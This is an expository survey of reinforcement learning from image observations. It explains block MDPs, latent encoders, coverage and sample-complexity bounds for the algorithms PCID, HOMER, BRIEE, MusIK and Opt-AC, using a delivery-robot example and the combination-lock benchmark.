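# Reinforcement learning from images: algorithms with proofs and the deep world models used in practice

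## Latent states, world models and what a guarantee says

Reinforcement learning is machine learning in which an agent, such as a game-playing program or a robot controller, learns from the consequences of its actions. At each step the agent receives information about its surroundings, chooses an action and collects a numerical reward. The information is often an image with thousands of pixels, even though only a handful of facts about the situation determine what happens next. Two lines of research therefore aim to learn a small hidden description of the situation from the images. The first develops algorithms with proofs of how much experience they need, while the second builds large neural-network systems, such as Dreamer and MuZero, that master games and control tasks but have no comparable proof.

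For example, a delivery robot might work in a building with ten rooms and one connecting door. The door is open or shut, and the robot either carries a parcel or does not, so there are 10 × 2 × 2 = 40 possible situations. The robot is not told which one it is in, but it has a camera that produces images of 64 by 64 grey pixels, each with 256 possible shades. There are 256^4096 possible images, a number with almost ten thousand digits.

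### Decision processes, policies and values

Theorists describe such a task as a Markov decision process, or MDP. *Reinforcement Learning under Latent Dynamics* (Amortila, Foster and colleagues, 2024) uses a version with a set of states, a set of actions, a transition rule P(x′ | x, a) giving the probability of each next state x′ after action a in state x, a reward rule, and a horizon H, the number of steps in an episode. "Markov" means that those probabilities depend only on the present state and action. Suppose the robot has four actions (drive, turn, handle the parcel, push the door) and twenty steps to bring the parcel to room seven, with a reward of 1 on delivery and 0 otherwise.

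A policy, written π, is a rule that picks an action, or a probability for each action, given what the agent currently receives. The value of a policy at step h is the total reward the agent can expect from there to the end of the episode:

V_h^π(x) = E^π( r_h + r_{h+1} + … + r_H | x_h = x )

Here E^π is the expectation over random outcomes when the agent follows π. The expected total reward over the whole episode is the policy's return, J(π). The robot earns 1 if it delivers in time and 0 otherwise, so J(π) is its probability of delivering in time, and an optimal policy π⋆ maximizes that probability.

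The theory is well developed for agents that observe the state directly and have few states. Steier (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, gives the best achievable rate for finding a policy within ε of optimal, which is on the order of |S| |A| H³ / ε² episodes, up to logarithmic factors, where |S| and |A| count the states and actions. This is manageable with forty states, but if the robot treats every picture as a separate state, |S| becomes the ten-thousand-digit number. Du, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2019), in *Provably efficient RL with Rich Observations via Latent State Decoding*, point out that this kind of dependence on |S| is unavoidable unless the problem has further structure.

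### Observations, encoders and world models

Both lines of work rely on the many possible pictures coming from only a few underlying situations. An observation is what the agent receives at each step, here a picture. A latent state is the small hidden description of the situation that produces the observation (room, parcel, door), or a learned stand-in for that description. The stand-in may be a list of numbers with no human-readable meaning. An encoder maps observations to latent states. A latent world model combines an encoder with learned rules that predict the next latent state and the reward.

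A world model must predict how its state changes under actions. *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (Kim, 2026) excludes networks that only compress images and generators of plausible video that maintain no stable state. In Kim's notation, the encoder computes the latent state z_t = φ(o₁, a₁, …, o_t) from the history of observations and actions, and the model learns p(z_{t+1} | z_t, a_t).

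Dreamer fits this description. In *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023) use one network to turn the current image and a running memory of the episode into a latent state. Other networks predict the next latent state and the reward, and one more reconstructs the image. The memory is useful to a robot that has just driven past the door, because the current image may show only a wall while the memory still holds whether the door was open.

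The theory papers and the literature on deep world models use "decoder" for opposite maps. Du and colleagues call the map from observation to latent state a "decoding function", and most theory papers follow them and write "decoder". For Dreamer, the survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists a "latent state encoder" that maps images to latent states and a "latent state decoder" that maps latent states to images. Below, "encoder" always means the map from observation to latent state, and "image decoder" means the reverse map.

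### The block MDP

Du and colleagues gave the basic theoretical model its name, the block Markov decision process. It has a finite set S of latent states, a finite set A of actions and a possibly infinite set X of observations. Two probability rules drive it: p(s′ | s, a) moves the latent state, and q(x | s) produces the observation. So far this is a general partially observable problem. What sets a block MDP apart is decodability, the assumption that no observation can come from two different latent states:

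supp q(· | s) ∩ supp q(· | s′) = ∅ whenever s ≠ s′

where "supp" means the set of observations that can occur. The observations then fall into separate blocks, one per latent state, and a perfect encoder φ⋆ exists that maps each observation to the state behind it. Transitions between pictures take the form

P(x′ | x, a) = q(x′ | φ⋆(x′)) · p(φ⋆(x′) | φ⋆(x), a)

Each picture determines a latent state. The next latent state depends on the current one and the action, and the next picture is drawn from the new state's block. Rewards depend on the picture only through its latent state.

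The robot's task is a block MDP if every picture reveals the room, the parcel and the door, but not if two rooms look alike or the door is out of view. Du and colleagues concede that assuming every observation reveals the latent state looks severe, but they argue that efficient learning requires it if the reward may depend arbitrarily on that state. *FLAMBE* (Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues, 2020) gives a construction that shows how much the assumption excludes. In these environments, a hidden variable with two values can generate all M observations, where M can be arbitrarily large. The two values share observations, so the variable can't always be decoded from what the robot sees, and any block MDP that describes such an environment needs M latent states.

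A second assumption, called realizability, is that the class Φ of candidate encoders the learner searches contains the true encoder, φ⋆ ∈ Φ. The class might be, for instance, all settings of the weights in a particular neural network. Algorithms that learn a full model also need the true model to be among their candidates. *Rich-Observation Reinforcement Learning with Continuous Latent Dynamics* (Song, Wu and colleagues, 2024) makes the same assumption for camera images of systems whose latent state varies continuously, such as the position of a robot. The assumption is strong because it requires the designer to have picked the right class in advance. Agarwal and colleagues show that, in a wider family of environments that contains the block MDPs, no guarantee can be independent of the number of observations without some assumption of this sort.

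### Why the class size enters as a logarithm

The number of candidate encoders, |Φ|, may be enormous, but it enters the bounds only through its logarithm. This follows from a standard statistical argument that Jiang and Xie (2025) start from in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*. For one fixed classifier, the error rate measured on n independent examples differs from the true rate by at most √(log(2/δ) / 2n), with probability at least 1 − δ. To cover all |Φ| candidates at once, we allow each a failure probability of δ/|Φ|, so that the total is at most δ. This widens the margin to √(log(2|Φ|/δ) / 2n).

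Going from a thousand candidates to a million raises the natural logarithm of their number from 6.9 to 13.8, so the number of examples needed roughly doubles at most. A network with a million 32-bit weights has at most 2^32,000,000 settings, which gives a logarithm of about 22 million. That is tiny compared with the number of possible images, but still a lot of episodes for a robot to run.

The log|Φ| term can also be very large. *The Sample Complexity of Policy Learning with Mu-Resets* (2026) contains a block MDP with four latent states and 2^(cH) observations at each step, for a constant c. Its encoder class contains every map that assigns equally many observations to each latent state. There are roughly 4^m such maps for m observations, so log|Φ| grows exponentially with the horizon. The learner almost never sees the same observation twice, and the encoder class provides no information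 about how to group new ones. A bound that is logarithmic in |Φ| is therefore useful only when Φ already rules out a great deal.

### What the theorems promise

A sample-complexity guarantee is a theorem of the following kind. Choose an accuracy ε and a failure probability δ. After N episodes the algorithm outputs a policy π̂ such that

Pr( J(π⋆) − J(π̂) ≤ ε ) ≥ 1 − δ

For block MDPs, the aim is for N to grow at most polynomially in |S|, |A|, H, log|Φ|, 1/ε and log(1/δ), and not to depend on the number of possible observations. Suppose the best possible policy for a delivery robot delivers 90% of parcels on time. With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, a training run has at least a 99% chance of producing a policy that delivers at least 85% on time.

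Near-optimal return is one of four easily confused claims that are called guarantees. It concerns how well the policy performs in the real environment. The robot can have a very inaccurate model of the back stairs and still meet this guarantee, provided that good deliveries never go that way.

Another claim is that the model is accurate on average over its training data. If ρ is the distribution of observations and actions in that data, and err(x, a) is the gap between what the model predicts after (x, a) and what really follows, then the claim is that the average of err(x, a) over ρ is small. Zhang, Song and colleagues (2022) prove a bound of this type in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Block MDPs* for the encoder-learning step of their algorithm BRIEE, and they warn that the data may not yet reflect enough exploration when the step runs. A low error on held-out recordings from the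 same robot is evidence only for this claim.

Accuracy in every reachable state is a much stronger demand. Agarwal and colleagues formalise it as "system identification": for every policy π and every step h,

E^π ‖ P̂_h(· | x_h, a_h) − P_h(· | x_h, a_h) ‖_TV ≤ ε

where P̂ is the learned transition rule and the TV (total variation) distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. Even this is an average, taken separately for each policy, so it gets weaker for places that are hard to reach. If the most determined policy reaches latent state s with probability μ(s), the average error inside s can be as large as ε/μ(s). With ε = 0.01, a room that some policy reaches half the time has an error of at most 0.02. For a room that no policy reaches more than once in two hundred episodes the bound is 2, which is empty, because this distance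 never exceeds 1.

System identification makes it possible to plan with the learned model for any reward, including one specified later. When total reward lies between 0 and 1, the model's prediction of any policy's return is off by at most Hε. The policy that is best in the model therefore has a true return within 2Hε of the optimum (0.04 for twenty steps and ε = 0.001). A guarantee of near-optimal return for a single reward does not extend to other rewards.

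Finally, a proof can be about behaviour inside the model. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose that developers equip an AI system with a proof that it meets a safety specification relative to a world model. A proof might show, for example, that the robot never drives onto the stairs in the model. If the model has the stairs in the wrong place, even a valid proof doesn't show that the robot will avoid the real ones. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore separately require that the model include all future effects relevant to the specification, which checking the proof does not establish.

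### Coverage

Whether accuracy on the data carries over to other situations depends on coverage: how well the training data represent the situations that another policy would reach. The policy that collected the data is the behaviour policy. For a different policy π, let d^π(x, a) be the share of its steps that it spends at observation x taking action a. Jiang and Xie measure coverage by the largest ratio

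C_π = max over (x, a) of d^π(x, a) / ρ(x, a)

A large C_π means poor coverage. The average error under π is at most C_π times the average error on the data, because each term's weight under π is at most C_π times its weight in the data.

An example with two latent states, a corridor and a stairwell, is enough to show the effect if we ignore actions. The behaviour policy spends nearly all its time in the corridor, where the model is perfect, but the model is always wrong in the stairwell.

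| | Corridor | Stairwell |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the training data | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Share of steps under the new policy | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Ratio of new share to data share | 0.51 | 50 |
| Error of the model | 0 | 1 |

The model's average error on the data is only 0.01, which looks excellent. Under the new policy it is 0.5, exactly the maximum under the bound, 50 × 0.01. If the behaviour policy had never entered the stairwell, the error on the data would be zero and the ratio infinite, but the error under the new policy would still be 0.5, and more recordings of the corridor would not reduce it.

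Block structure makes it possible for a data distribution to cover astronomically many pictures. If the data are spread evenly over latent states and actions, the probability q(x | s) of a particular picture appears in both the numerator and the denominator of the ratio and cancels. The ratio is then at most |S| |A|, or 160 for the robot, under any policy. Xie, Foster and colleagues (2022), in *The Role of Coverage in Online Reinforcement Learning*, call the best ratio that any data distribution could achieve "coverability". Even when a good distribution exists, the agent still has to find policies that lead to each latent state. A set of policies that together reach every reachable latent state with reasonable probability is called a policy cover.

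In 2022, Zhang and colleagues described a gap between theory and practice in the field. Theoretically sound methods often relied on strong assumptions, and researchers seldom tested or even implemented them, while the methods that worked in practice had no guarantees even under stylised assumptions. Using a learned world model to prove a system safe requires strengths from both kinds of method: a model rich enough to describe the real environment, and grounds for trusting that model in every situation the system might reach.

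## How the provable algorithms work and what they prove

With a perfect encoder, the delivery robot could explore the building using textbook methods. It would keep a counter for each pair of latent state and action, 160 in all for its 40 states and four actions, and steer towards the pairs it had tried least. Without the encoder, it can't determine which counter to raise. Learning the encoder first from recordings of random wandering doesn't solve this, because a robot that starts at the loading bay mostly records the loading bay, and those images contain no information for distinguishing room six from room seven.

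Misra, Henaff and colleagues (2019), in *Kinematic State Abstraction and Provably Efficient Rich-Observation Reinforcement Learning*, call exploring and learning an encoder interlocking problems, because a learner needs a good encoder to explore efficiently and wide exploration to learn a good encoder. Exploring at random does not help much. In the task they use to test their algorithm, random actions find the best reward with probability 10^−100. The algorithms in this section all alternate between the two problems, using a rough encoder to explore somewhat further and then using the new data to improve the encoder.

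### PCID: grouping pictures by what came before them

Du and colleagues published PCID ("policy cover via inductive decoding") along with their definition of the block MDP. The algorithm works through the episode one time step at a time. Every episode starts in the same latent state, so step 1 needs no encoder. After finishing step h − 1, PCID has an encoder for the pictures at that step and a policy cover that reaches all of that step's latent states.

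To extend both to step h, the agent runs a randomly chosen policy from the cover and then takes a random action. It records the latent state it left (according to the encoder), the action and the new picture. A regression model then learns to predict, from the new picture alone, which state and action came before it. Several routes may lead to the same room, in which case the least-squares answer is the probability of each route:

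b(s, a | s′) = p(s′ | s, a) ν(s, a) / Σ p(s′ | s̃, ã) ν(s̃, ã)

Here ν(s, a) is the share of the data in which the agent took action a in state s, and the sum runs over all such pairs. This list of probabilities depends on the picture only through its latent state, so all pictures of room six get the same list, however much the lighting varies. PCID therefore clusters the lists and treats each cluster as a latent state, which gives it an encoder for step h. It estimates the transition probabilities between clusters by counting. It then works backwards from each new state to compute the policy most likely to reach it, and these policies form the next cover.

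The proof needs two assumptions beyond decodability and realizability. One is separability: the lists b for any two latent states must differ by at least some margin γ. The other is reachability. If μ(s) is the probability with which the best policy for the purpose reaches state s, then η = min μ(s), the value for the hardest state to reach, must not be too small. The regression at each step then takes on the order of

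|S|⁴ |A|⁴ H log|G| / (ε η³ γ²)

episodes, where G is the class of candidate regression functions and the resulting cover reaches every state with probability at least μ(s) − ε. The theorem holds only for ε below the order of η³γ / (|S|⁴|A|³H), so even a user who wants a crude cover has to pay for a fine one.

The guarantee is much better when each action in a given state has only one possible outcome. Then η = 1, γ takes its largest possible value, 2, and a simpler version of PCID finds a perfect cover in about |S|²|A|²H log|G| episodes, which is 512,000 log|G| for the robot.

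Separability fails when two states have the same past. Suppose that whenever the robot opens a cupboard, the parcel is on the left or the right shelf with equal probability. The same states and actions precede both states in the same proportions, so γ = 0 and PCID puts them into one cluster. Its policies depend only on the cluster, so the robot can't reach left in one case and right in the other.

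### HOMER: telling real transitions from fake ones

HOMER, the algorithm of Misra and colleagues, does without separability. It also proceeds step by step, but with a different training problem. The agent uses its current policy cover and a random action to collect two independent transitions, (x₁, a₁, x₁′) and (x₂, a₂, x₂′). It then flips a coin. On heads it stores the real transition (x₁, a₁, x₁′), and on tails it stores the fake (x₁, a₁, x₂′), which joins the start of one to the end of the other. A classifier learns to tell real from fake, and the best possible classifier outputs

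p(s′ | s, a) / ( p(s′ | s, a) + ρ(s′) )

where s and s′ are the latent states behind the two pictures and ρ(s′) is how often s′ turns up in the data as an endpoint. If an action leads to room six half the time, and room six makes up a tenth of all endpoints, the answer is 0.5 / 0.6, or 0.83. If the action can't lead to room six, the answer is 0.

Again the answer depends only on latent states. HOMER uses this fact by giving the classifier a bottleneck, an encoder that maps each picture to one of N labels. With unlimited data, two pictures at step h share a label only if they have the same past, as defined by the lists b above. Misra and colleagues call such pictures backward kinematically inseparable. The left-shelf and right-shelf pictures may therefore still share a label, but here it does no harm. A policy that is best at reaching one is also best at reaching the other, so one policy per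 label is enough for exploration. HOMER's policies take the picture itself as input, so they can still act differently in the two cases.

HOMER builds the cover using rewards it defines itself. For each label i, the reward is 1 for reaching an image with label i at step h, and 0 otherwise. HOMER optimises this reward backwards, starting from the last action. It learns which action works best from the states the earlier covers reach, fixes that choice, and moves one step back. It can't extend the policies it already has, because the best route to a state at step h may not begin with the best route to any state at step h − 1.

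With N = |S|, Misra and colleagues prove that HOMER finds policies that reach every latent state at least half as often as the best policy could, and an ε-optimal policy for a given reward. Leaving out logarithmic factors and δ, it needs about

|S|⁸|A|⁴H / η³ + |S|⁶|A|H log|Φ| / η³ + ( |S|⁵|A|H⁴ / η² + |S|²|A|H³ / ε² ) log|Π|

episodes, where Π is the class of candidate policies. This class has to contain the best choice at each step for every internal reward and every way of continuing, which is a stronger demand than containing one good policy.

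HOMER's weak point is its dependence on η. If even the best policy for reaching some storeroom gets there in only one of 200 episodes, 1/η³ is at least 8 million, even if no parcels ever need to go there. The designer also has to give HOMER a lower bound on η in advance. Zhang and colleagues object that nobody can guarantee or verify such a bound, and they designed BRIEE to work without one.

### BRIEE: how it collects data and learns features

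BRIEE stands for "block-structured representation learning with interleaved explore and exploit". In each round, it collects data, updates the encoders for all time steps, computes exploration bonuses and plans a new policy. It never builds an explicit policy cover.

For each step h, the agent collects two kinds of data with its latest policy, and the proof uses both. For the first, it follows the policy up to step h, takes a random action, and stores the image before the action, the action, and the image after it. For the second, it follows the policy only up to step h − 1, takes random actions at steps h − 1 and h, and stores the same three items for step h only.

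For a picture x and action a, the encoder defines a feature vector φ(x, a), a list of |S||A| numbers that are all 0 except for a 1 at the position for that action and the encoder's label for x. Taking the dot product of φ(x, a) with a list of weights w looks up one weight in a table with a row for each label and a column for each action.

Now take any function f of the next picture, such as "1 if the robot is in room six". In a block MDP its expected value depends only on the present latent state and the action, so with the true encoder some table gives it exactly. If an encoder merges two states with different futures, there is some f that no table can predict. BRIEE therefore sets a search for the worst f against the search for an encoder. Ideally it would solve

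min over φ, max over f, min over w, of E( w·φ(x, a) − E[f(x′) | x, a] )²

which is what Zhang and colleagues call adversarial training, with each f a "discriminator". The discriminators come from a class built on candidate encoders for the next step, and it includes the kinds of value function that the planner will need.

The inner expectation E[f(x′) | x, a] is a problem, because the agent sees one next picture for each x and a, and will probably never see the same x again. If f(x′) simply replaces the expectation, the loss splits into two parts:

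E( w·φ(x, a) − f(x′) )² = E( w·φ(x, a) − E[f(x′) | x, a] )² + E Var( f(x′) | x, a )

The variance depends on f but not on the encoder, so the search for the worst f will favor functions with high variance.

Suppose, for example, that a lamp in the building is on half the time at random, and the current encoder can't tell an open door from a shut one. The door is open in a tenth of the recordings, and driving forward takes the robot through it if it is open. For f = "the lamp is on", every encoder has a loss of 0.25. For f = "the robot got through the door", the faulty encoder can do no better than always predict 0.1, which gives a loss of 0.09. The search for the largest loss therefore picks the lamp and never finds the fault.

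BRIEE's remedy is to subtract the smallest loss that any candidate encoder can achieve on the same f:

min over φ, max over f, of [ min over w of E( w·φ − f(x′) )² − min over w̃, φ̃ of E( w̃·φ̃ − f(x′) )² ]

With enough data, the true encoder's loss equals the variance. The lamp now scores 0.25 − 0.25 = 0 and the door scores 0.09 − 0 = 0.09, so the search finds the door. This objective comes from the earlier algorithm MOFFLE.

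In practice, BRIEE alternates between the two searches. It finds a function that the current features can't predict, adds it to a list, fits new features that predict everything on the list, and repeats until no function scores above a threshold. Zhang and colleagues prove that, for block MDPs, this process ends after a polynomial number of rounds.

### BRIEE: bonuses, planning and optimism

The new encoder gives the robot its counters, at least approximately. Let N(φ(x), a) be the number of times the recordings contain action a in a picture with the same label as x. The exploration bonus is

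b(x, a) = min{ α / √(λ + N(φ(x), a)), 2 }

For example, if α = λ = 1, an untried action gets a bonus of 1 and an action tried 99 times gets 0.1. The planner adds these bonuses to the real rewards.

BRIEE plans backwards from the end of the episode. At each step, it fits a least-squares regression that uses φ(x, a) to predict the value of the next picture x′ under the choices already planned for later steps. With features of this form, the regression essentially averages the next values within each table entry. BRIEE then adds the reward and the bonus to this prediction, and the new policy picks the action with the highest total.

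The proof that this works rests on optimism. Call the total that the planner expects for its chosen policy π̂, bonuses included, the planned value. The model may undervalue the optimal policy π⋆, but the bonuses are large enough to make up for it, apart from a small term σ that shrinks as data accumulate. With high probability the planned value is therefore at least J(π⋆) − σ, which gives

J(π⋆) − J(π̂) ≤ (planned value of π̂) − J(π̂) + σ

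The right-hand side no longer contains the unknown optimal policy. It is now the amount by which the planner overrated π̂, the policy it chose, and this is a sum of bonuses and model errors along the path π̂ takes. If the sum is small, π̂ is nearly optimal. A large sum means that π̂ leads to situations with little data, so running it in the next round collects more data there. Because there are only |S||A| counters per step, the robot can't keep finding ones with low counts for long.

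The last sentence leaves a gap, because BRIEE relearns the encoder in every round, and counts under one encoder don't carry over to another. The proof closes this gap by using the fact that how often a policy reaches a given situation at step h depends only on the true latent states and actions it passes through at step h − 1. These don't change, so the proof can add up visits to them over all rounds, even though the algorithm never learns which ones they are.

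The theorem then states that BRIEE finds an ε-optimal policy with probability at least 1 − δ after at most on the order of

H⁹ |A|¹⁴ |S|⁸ log( H|A||S||Φ| / δε ) / ε⁴

episodes, in any block MDP with a realizable encoder class and total reward between 0 and 1. The policy it returns picks one of the policies from all rounds at random for each episode. If the designer sets all rewards to zero during exploration, a variant collects data good enough to plan for any later reward that depends only on the latent state and the action.

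For the robot, with ε = 0.05, the bound is about 10^38 episodes, leaving out the logarithmic factor. That is far too many to run, so the bound is useless for planning training, but it does show how the requirement grows with the horizon. Doubling the horizon multiplies the bound by about 512, whereas for random search in a task where one wrong action forfeits the reward, doubling the horizon squares the number of episodes needed.

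The factor 1/ε⁴ comes from the encoder-learning step. Its mean squared error shrinks only as 1/√n after n rounds, so the root mean squared error shrinks as n^(−1/4), and reaching an error of ε takes about 1/ε⁴ rounds. The best possible rate is 1/ε².

### MusIK: predicting one's own earlier action

*Representation Learning with Multi-Step Inverse Kinematics* (Mhammedi, Foster and Rakhlin, 2023) introduces MusIK, an efficient algorithm which reaches that rate without BRIEE's adversarial objective or HOMER's reachability assumption. MusIK learns an encoder by predicting which action the agent took, given the picture before the action and a picture from some later step.

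Practitioners had long used the one-step version, which predicts the action from two successive pictures. An encoder trained this way can merge states with different futures. For example, suppose two floors of a building look different but have corridors of the same shape. The shift between two frames shows whether the robot turned left or right, so the encoder need not represent the floor. But if room seven is to the left on one floor and to the right on the other, the encoder must represent the floor to predict the turn from the current picture and a picture of room seven twelve steps later.

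MusIK builds a policy cover for step h by working backwards from h − 1. At each earlier step t it already holds |S| partial policies that lead from t + 1 to h. The agent runs a policy from the cover for step t, takes a random action a, then runs one of the partial policies, number j, also chosen at random. A model learns to predict the pair (a, j) from the encoded pictures at steps t and h. By Bayes' rule, since all pairs were equally likely beforehand,

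P(a, j | s_t, s_h) is proportional to P(s_h | s_t, a, j)

so the pair that the model finds most probable for a given destination is also the pair most likely to get there. If going left reaches the destination with probability 0.6 and going right with 0.2, for the same j, the model gives left three times the probability of right. Prediction thus doubles as planning. The index j takes care of a bookkeeping problem, which is that nobody has told the algorithm which partial policy leads to which state.

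The theorem uses a looser kind of policy cover. For every latent state that some policy reaches with probability at least ε, MusIK's cover contains a policy that reaches it at least a quarter as often as the best one. The cover can omit less reachable states because they contribute little to any policy's expected reward. MusIK needs about |S|¹⁰|A|²H⁴ (|S|³|A| + log|Φ|) / ε² episodes and assumes only decodability and a realizable encoder class. Finding a near-optimal policy requires lowering the probability threshold to ε / (2|S|H²), which multiplies this bound by 4|S|²H⁴. Before this work, nobody knew whether a step-by-step method could succeed without either optimism or the reachability assumption.

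### The bounds side by side

Zhang and colleagues and Mhammedi and colleagues compare their algorithms with three others. OLIVE, from 2017, keeps all value functions compatible with the data, acts on the most optimistic one, and discards those that no longer fit. REP-UCB adds bonuses much as BRIEE does but learns a full model, including how latent states generate pictures. BRIEE takes its feature objective from MOFFLE, the third algorithm. In the table, S and A are the numbers of latent states and actions, L is log|Φ|, and M is the logarithm of the number of candidate models for generating pictures. The table omits constants and smaller logarithmic factors.

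| Algorithm | Episodes | Needs reachability | Computable |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLIVE | S³A²H³L / ε² | no | no |
| REP-UCB | S⁴A²H⁵(L + M) / ε² | no | yes |
| MOFFLE | S⁷A¹³H⁸L / min(ε²η, η⁵) | yes | yes |
| HOMER | S⁶AH(S²A³ + L) / min(ε², η³) | yes | yes |
| BRIEE | S⁸A¹⁴H⁹L / ε⁴ | no | yes |
| MusIK (cover only) | S¹⁰A²H⁴(S³A + L) / ε² | no | yes |

The HOMER entry shortens the bound given above. Some papers count latent states per time step and others count them over the whole episode, so small differences in the powers of H mean little.

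OLIVE has the best bound but is the only one of these algorithms that nobody can run at scale. It has to search for value functions that satisfy constraints at all time steps at once, which is intractable even when there are few states and the agent observes them directly. REP-UCB has the next best bound, but its candidate class must contain the true process that turns a latent state into an image. For a camera in a building, that process is far harder to write down than an encoder, and M may be enormous.

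Here, calling an algorithm "computable" means only that it is efficient if another program can solve its training problems, such as regression over the class of encoders, to near-optimality. With neural networks, gradient descent usually finds good solutions but is not guaranteed to find near-optimal ones. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) notes that learning in block MDPs is typically intractable without such a program.

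### Continuous latent states

The counters in all these algorithms presuppose a finite list of latent states. A robot arm has joint angles, and it never has exactly the same ones twice. Song and colleagues extend the theory to this case in a framework they call RichCLD, for rich observations with continuous latent dynamics. In place of finiteness they assume that nearby states and actions have similar consequences:

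‖ P(· | s, a) − P(· | s′, a′) ‖_TV ≤ D( (s, a), (s′, a′) )

where D is a distance between state–action pairs. Rewards must vary just as smoothly.

Measuring similarity by total variation makes the condition strict. Smooth dynamics with Gaussian noise added at each step can satisfy it, but smooth deterministic dynamics generally can't, because two slightly different starting points then lead to two different outcomes, and the total variation distance between those outcomes is 1 however close they are. One much weaker condition, that only the optimal value functions vary smoothly, is provably not enough. Under that condition, any algorithm needs, in the worst case, a number of episodes that grows with |Φ| itself, with the square root of the number of observations, or exponentially with the horizon, whichever is smallest. It is not known whether a condition in between would be enough.

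Their practical algorithm, CRIEE, closely follows BRIEE, using the same kind of adversarial objective with the same subtracted term, but it replaces the lookup table with a prediction function that must vary smoothly with the latent state. It computes bonuses by dividing the learned latent space into small cells and counting visits to each. The training problems of HOMER and MusIK are harder to adapt because their ideal predictors are ratios of probabilities, which can jump between neighbouring states even when the probabilities change smoothly.

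When states and actions are continuous, the bounds grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. Song and colleagues first prove a bound for an algorithm too slow to run. It grows as 1/ε to the power 2d_SA + d_A + 2, where ε is the permitted error, d_SA is the dimension of states and actions together, and d_A is that of actions alone. For a point moving in the plane, with two-dimensional states and actions, the power is 12, so halving the permitted error multiplies the bound by 4,096. If the agent sees the state directly, the power is 6. CRIEE's exponent is larger and grows with the square of the dimension. All of these bounds are too large to be useful for a robot arm with seven joints.

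### Newer bounds

The strongest recent theorem is in *Breaking the Computational Barrier*, where Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) study low-rank MDPs. These are decision processes in which the probability of the next observation is a product of two lists of d numbers, one computed from the present observation and action and the other from the next observation. Every block MDP is one, with d at most |S|, because the next picture always comes from a mixture of |S| blocks. The authors' algorithm, Opt-AC, needs about

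H⁵ d³ |A|² log(|Θ|/δ) / ε²

episodes, where Θ is the class of candidate models. That improves the best earlier bound by a factor of d. With d = 40 the robot's figure is about 10^15 before the logarithm, compared with BRIEE's 10^38. The best known lower bound, Hd|A|/ε², is still far below.

Like REP-UCB, Opt-AC fits a model to the data by maximum likelihood and adds bonuses. It plans backwards through the episode, one step at a time, rather than solving the whole planning problem at once. At each step, it estimates how good each action would be given the choices already fixed for later steps, and picks the best one. Each estimate reduces to ordinary regression.

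With images, Opt-AC has the same difficulty as REP-UCB, because it needs a realizable model of the whole transition from one image to the next. It also needs a source of sample observations that covers wherever the optimal policy would go in the learned model. Huang and colleagues suggest drawing states uniformly, which is reasonable for a pendulum with a few coordinates, but a uniformly drawn array of 64 by 64 pixels is almost certain to be noise. Poor coverage means the regressions must be more accurate, possibly more accurate than is achievable, though it doesn't increase the number of real episodes.

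Other recent work proves sharper results under stricter conditions. *Asymptotically optimal reinforcement learning in Block Markov Decision Processes* (2025) analyses explicit procedures for recovering the latent states, but assumes that every policy reaches every state reasonably often. This assumption removes most of the exploration problem that PCID and HOMER were designed to solve.

### Wrong classes and hidden states

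None of these theorems applies if the encoder class, or the model class where there is one, excludes the truth. In BRIEE, the subtracted term equals the unavoidable noise only because the true encoder is among the candidates. Suppose every candidate confuses an open door with a shut one. Then the best candidate also has a loss of 0.09 on the door function, the difference is 0.09 − 0.09 = 0, and training ends with an encoder that still can't distinguish the two. The bonuses are then computed from merged counters, so the planned value is no longer guaranteed to be optimistic.

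More data can't fix this, and a better algorithm may not be able to either. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves a lower bound on the number of episodes using block MDPs with only three latent states per step and a policy class that lacks the optimal policy. For the wider family of low-rank MDPs, Zhang and colleagues cite a proof that a learner given only such a policy class can't avoid exponential complexity. Small errors in the class might be harmless. Huang and colleagues show that many smooth systems are approximately low-rank, but they leave a guarantee for the approximate case to future work.

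The theorems also don't cover observations that fail to reveal the latent state. If two rooms look identical, what follows a picture depends on how the robot got there, and therefore on which policy collected the data. No encoder that takes a single picture as input can then be correct, whatever encoders the class contains.

A user would want to know beforehand whether the assumptions hold. For value functions that are linear in fixed features, Steier suggests fitting them to data from a random policy and checking whether held-out error grows with the horizon. This test can expose a bad function class, but passing it is no evidence about the rooms that a random policy never reaches.

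## What the provable algorithms have been tested on

Researchers tested PCID, HOMER and BRIEE on artificial tasks called combination locks, in which one wrong action at any step forfeits the final reward. The designers of such a task know whether an algorithm's assumptions hold in it. They also know every latent state and the best policy, so they can check what the algorithm has learned, and they can make exploration harder by adding steps.

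### The combination lock

Misra and colleagues designed the version that later work adopted, the "diabolical combination lock". An episode has H steps, with ten possible actions at each. Each step has three latent states, two good and one bad, and every episode starts in one of the two good states with equal probability. Each good state has one correct action, drawn at random before training and then fixed. The correct action leads to one of the next step's two good states, again with equal probability. The other nine lead to the next step's bad state, and the agent can never return to a good one. An agent that takes the correct action in a good state at the last step earns a reward of 1.

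With H = 100, random play has to succeed at a one-in-ten chance 100 times in a row, so it opens the lock with probability 10^−100. Memorising a sequence of actions doesn't work either, because the agent has to use its observations to tell which of two good states it is in. Chance decides the state at each step, and in a typical lock the two states need different actions at 90 of the 100 steps, so any fixed sequence succeeds with probability at most 2^−90.

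A small reward also misleads the agent, which receives 0.1 with probability one half when it falls from a good state into the bad one. Until it first opens the lock, its average reward per episode is 0.05, whether it falls at step 1 or at step 99. A longer run of correct actions brings no extra reward during this time, and an algorithm that discounts later rewards will favour falling at once.

To make an observation, the designers start with a list of 0s and change one entry to 1 to mark the latent state and another to mark the time step. They add Gaussian noise, pad the list with zeros until its length is a power of two, and multiply it by a fixed Hadamard matrix, a square table of 1s and −1s that spreads each entry over the whole list. For H = 100, the observation has 128 numbers.

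This is still far simpler than a camera image, because another fixed matrix undoes the mixing, so a linear encoder can recover the state. Gaussian noise can turn any list into any other, so the state is not strictly decodable, but this rarely matters here. In the settings Zhang and colleagues report for their own runs, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, while the codes of two latent states are √2 apart. The noise would have to exceed seven standard deviations to make one state look more like another.

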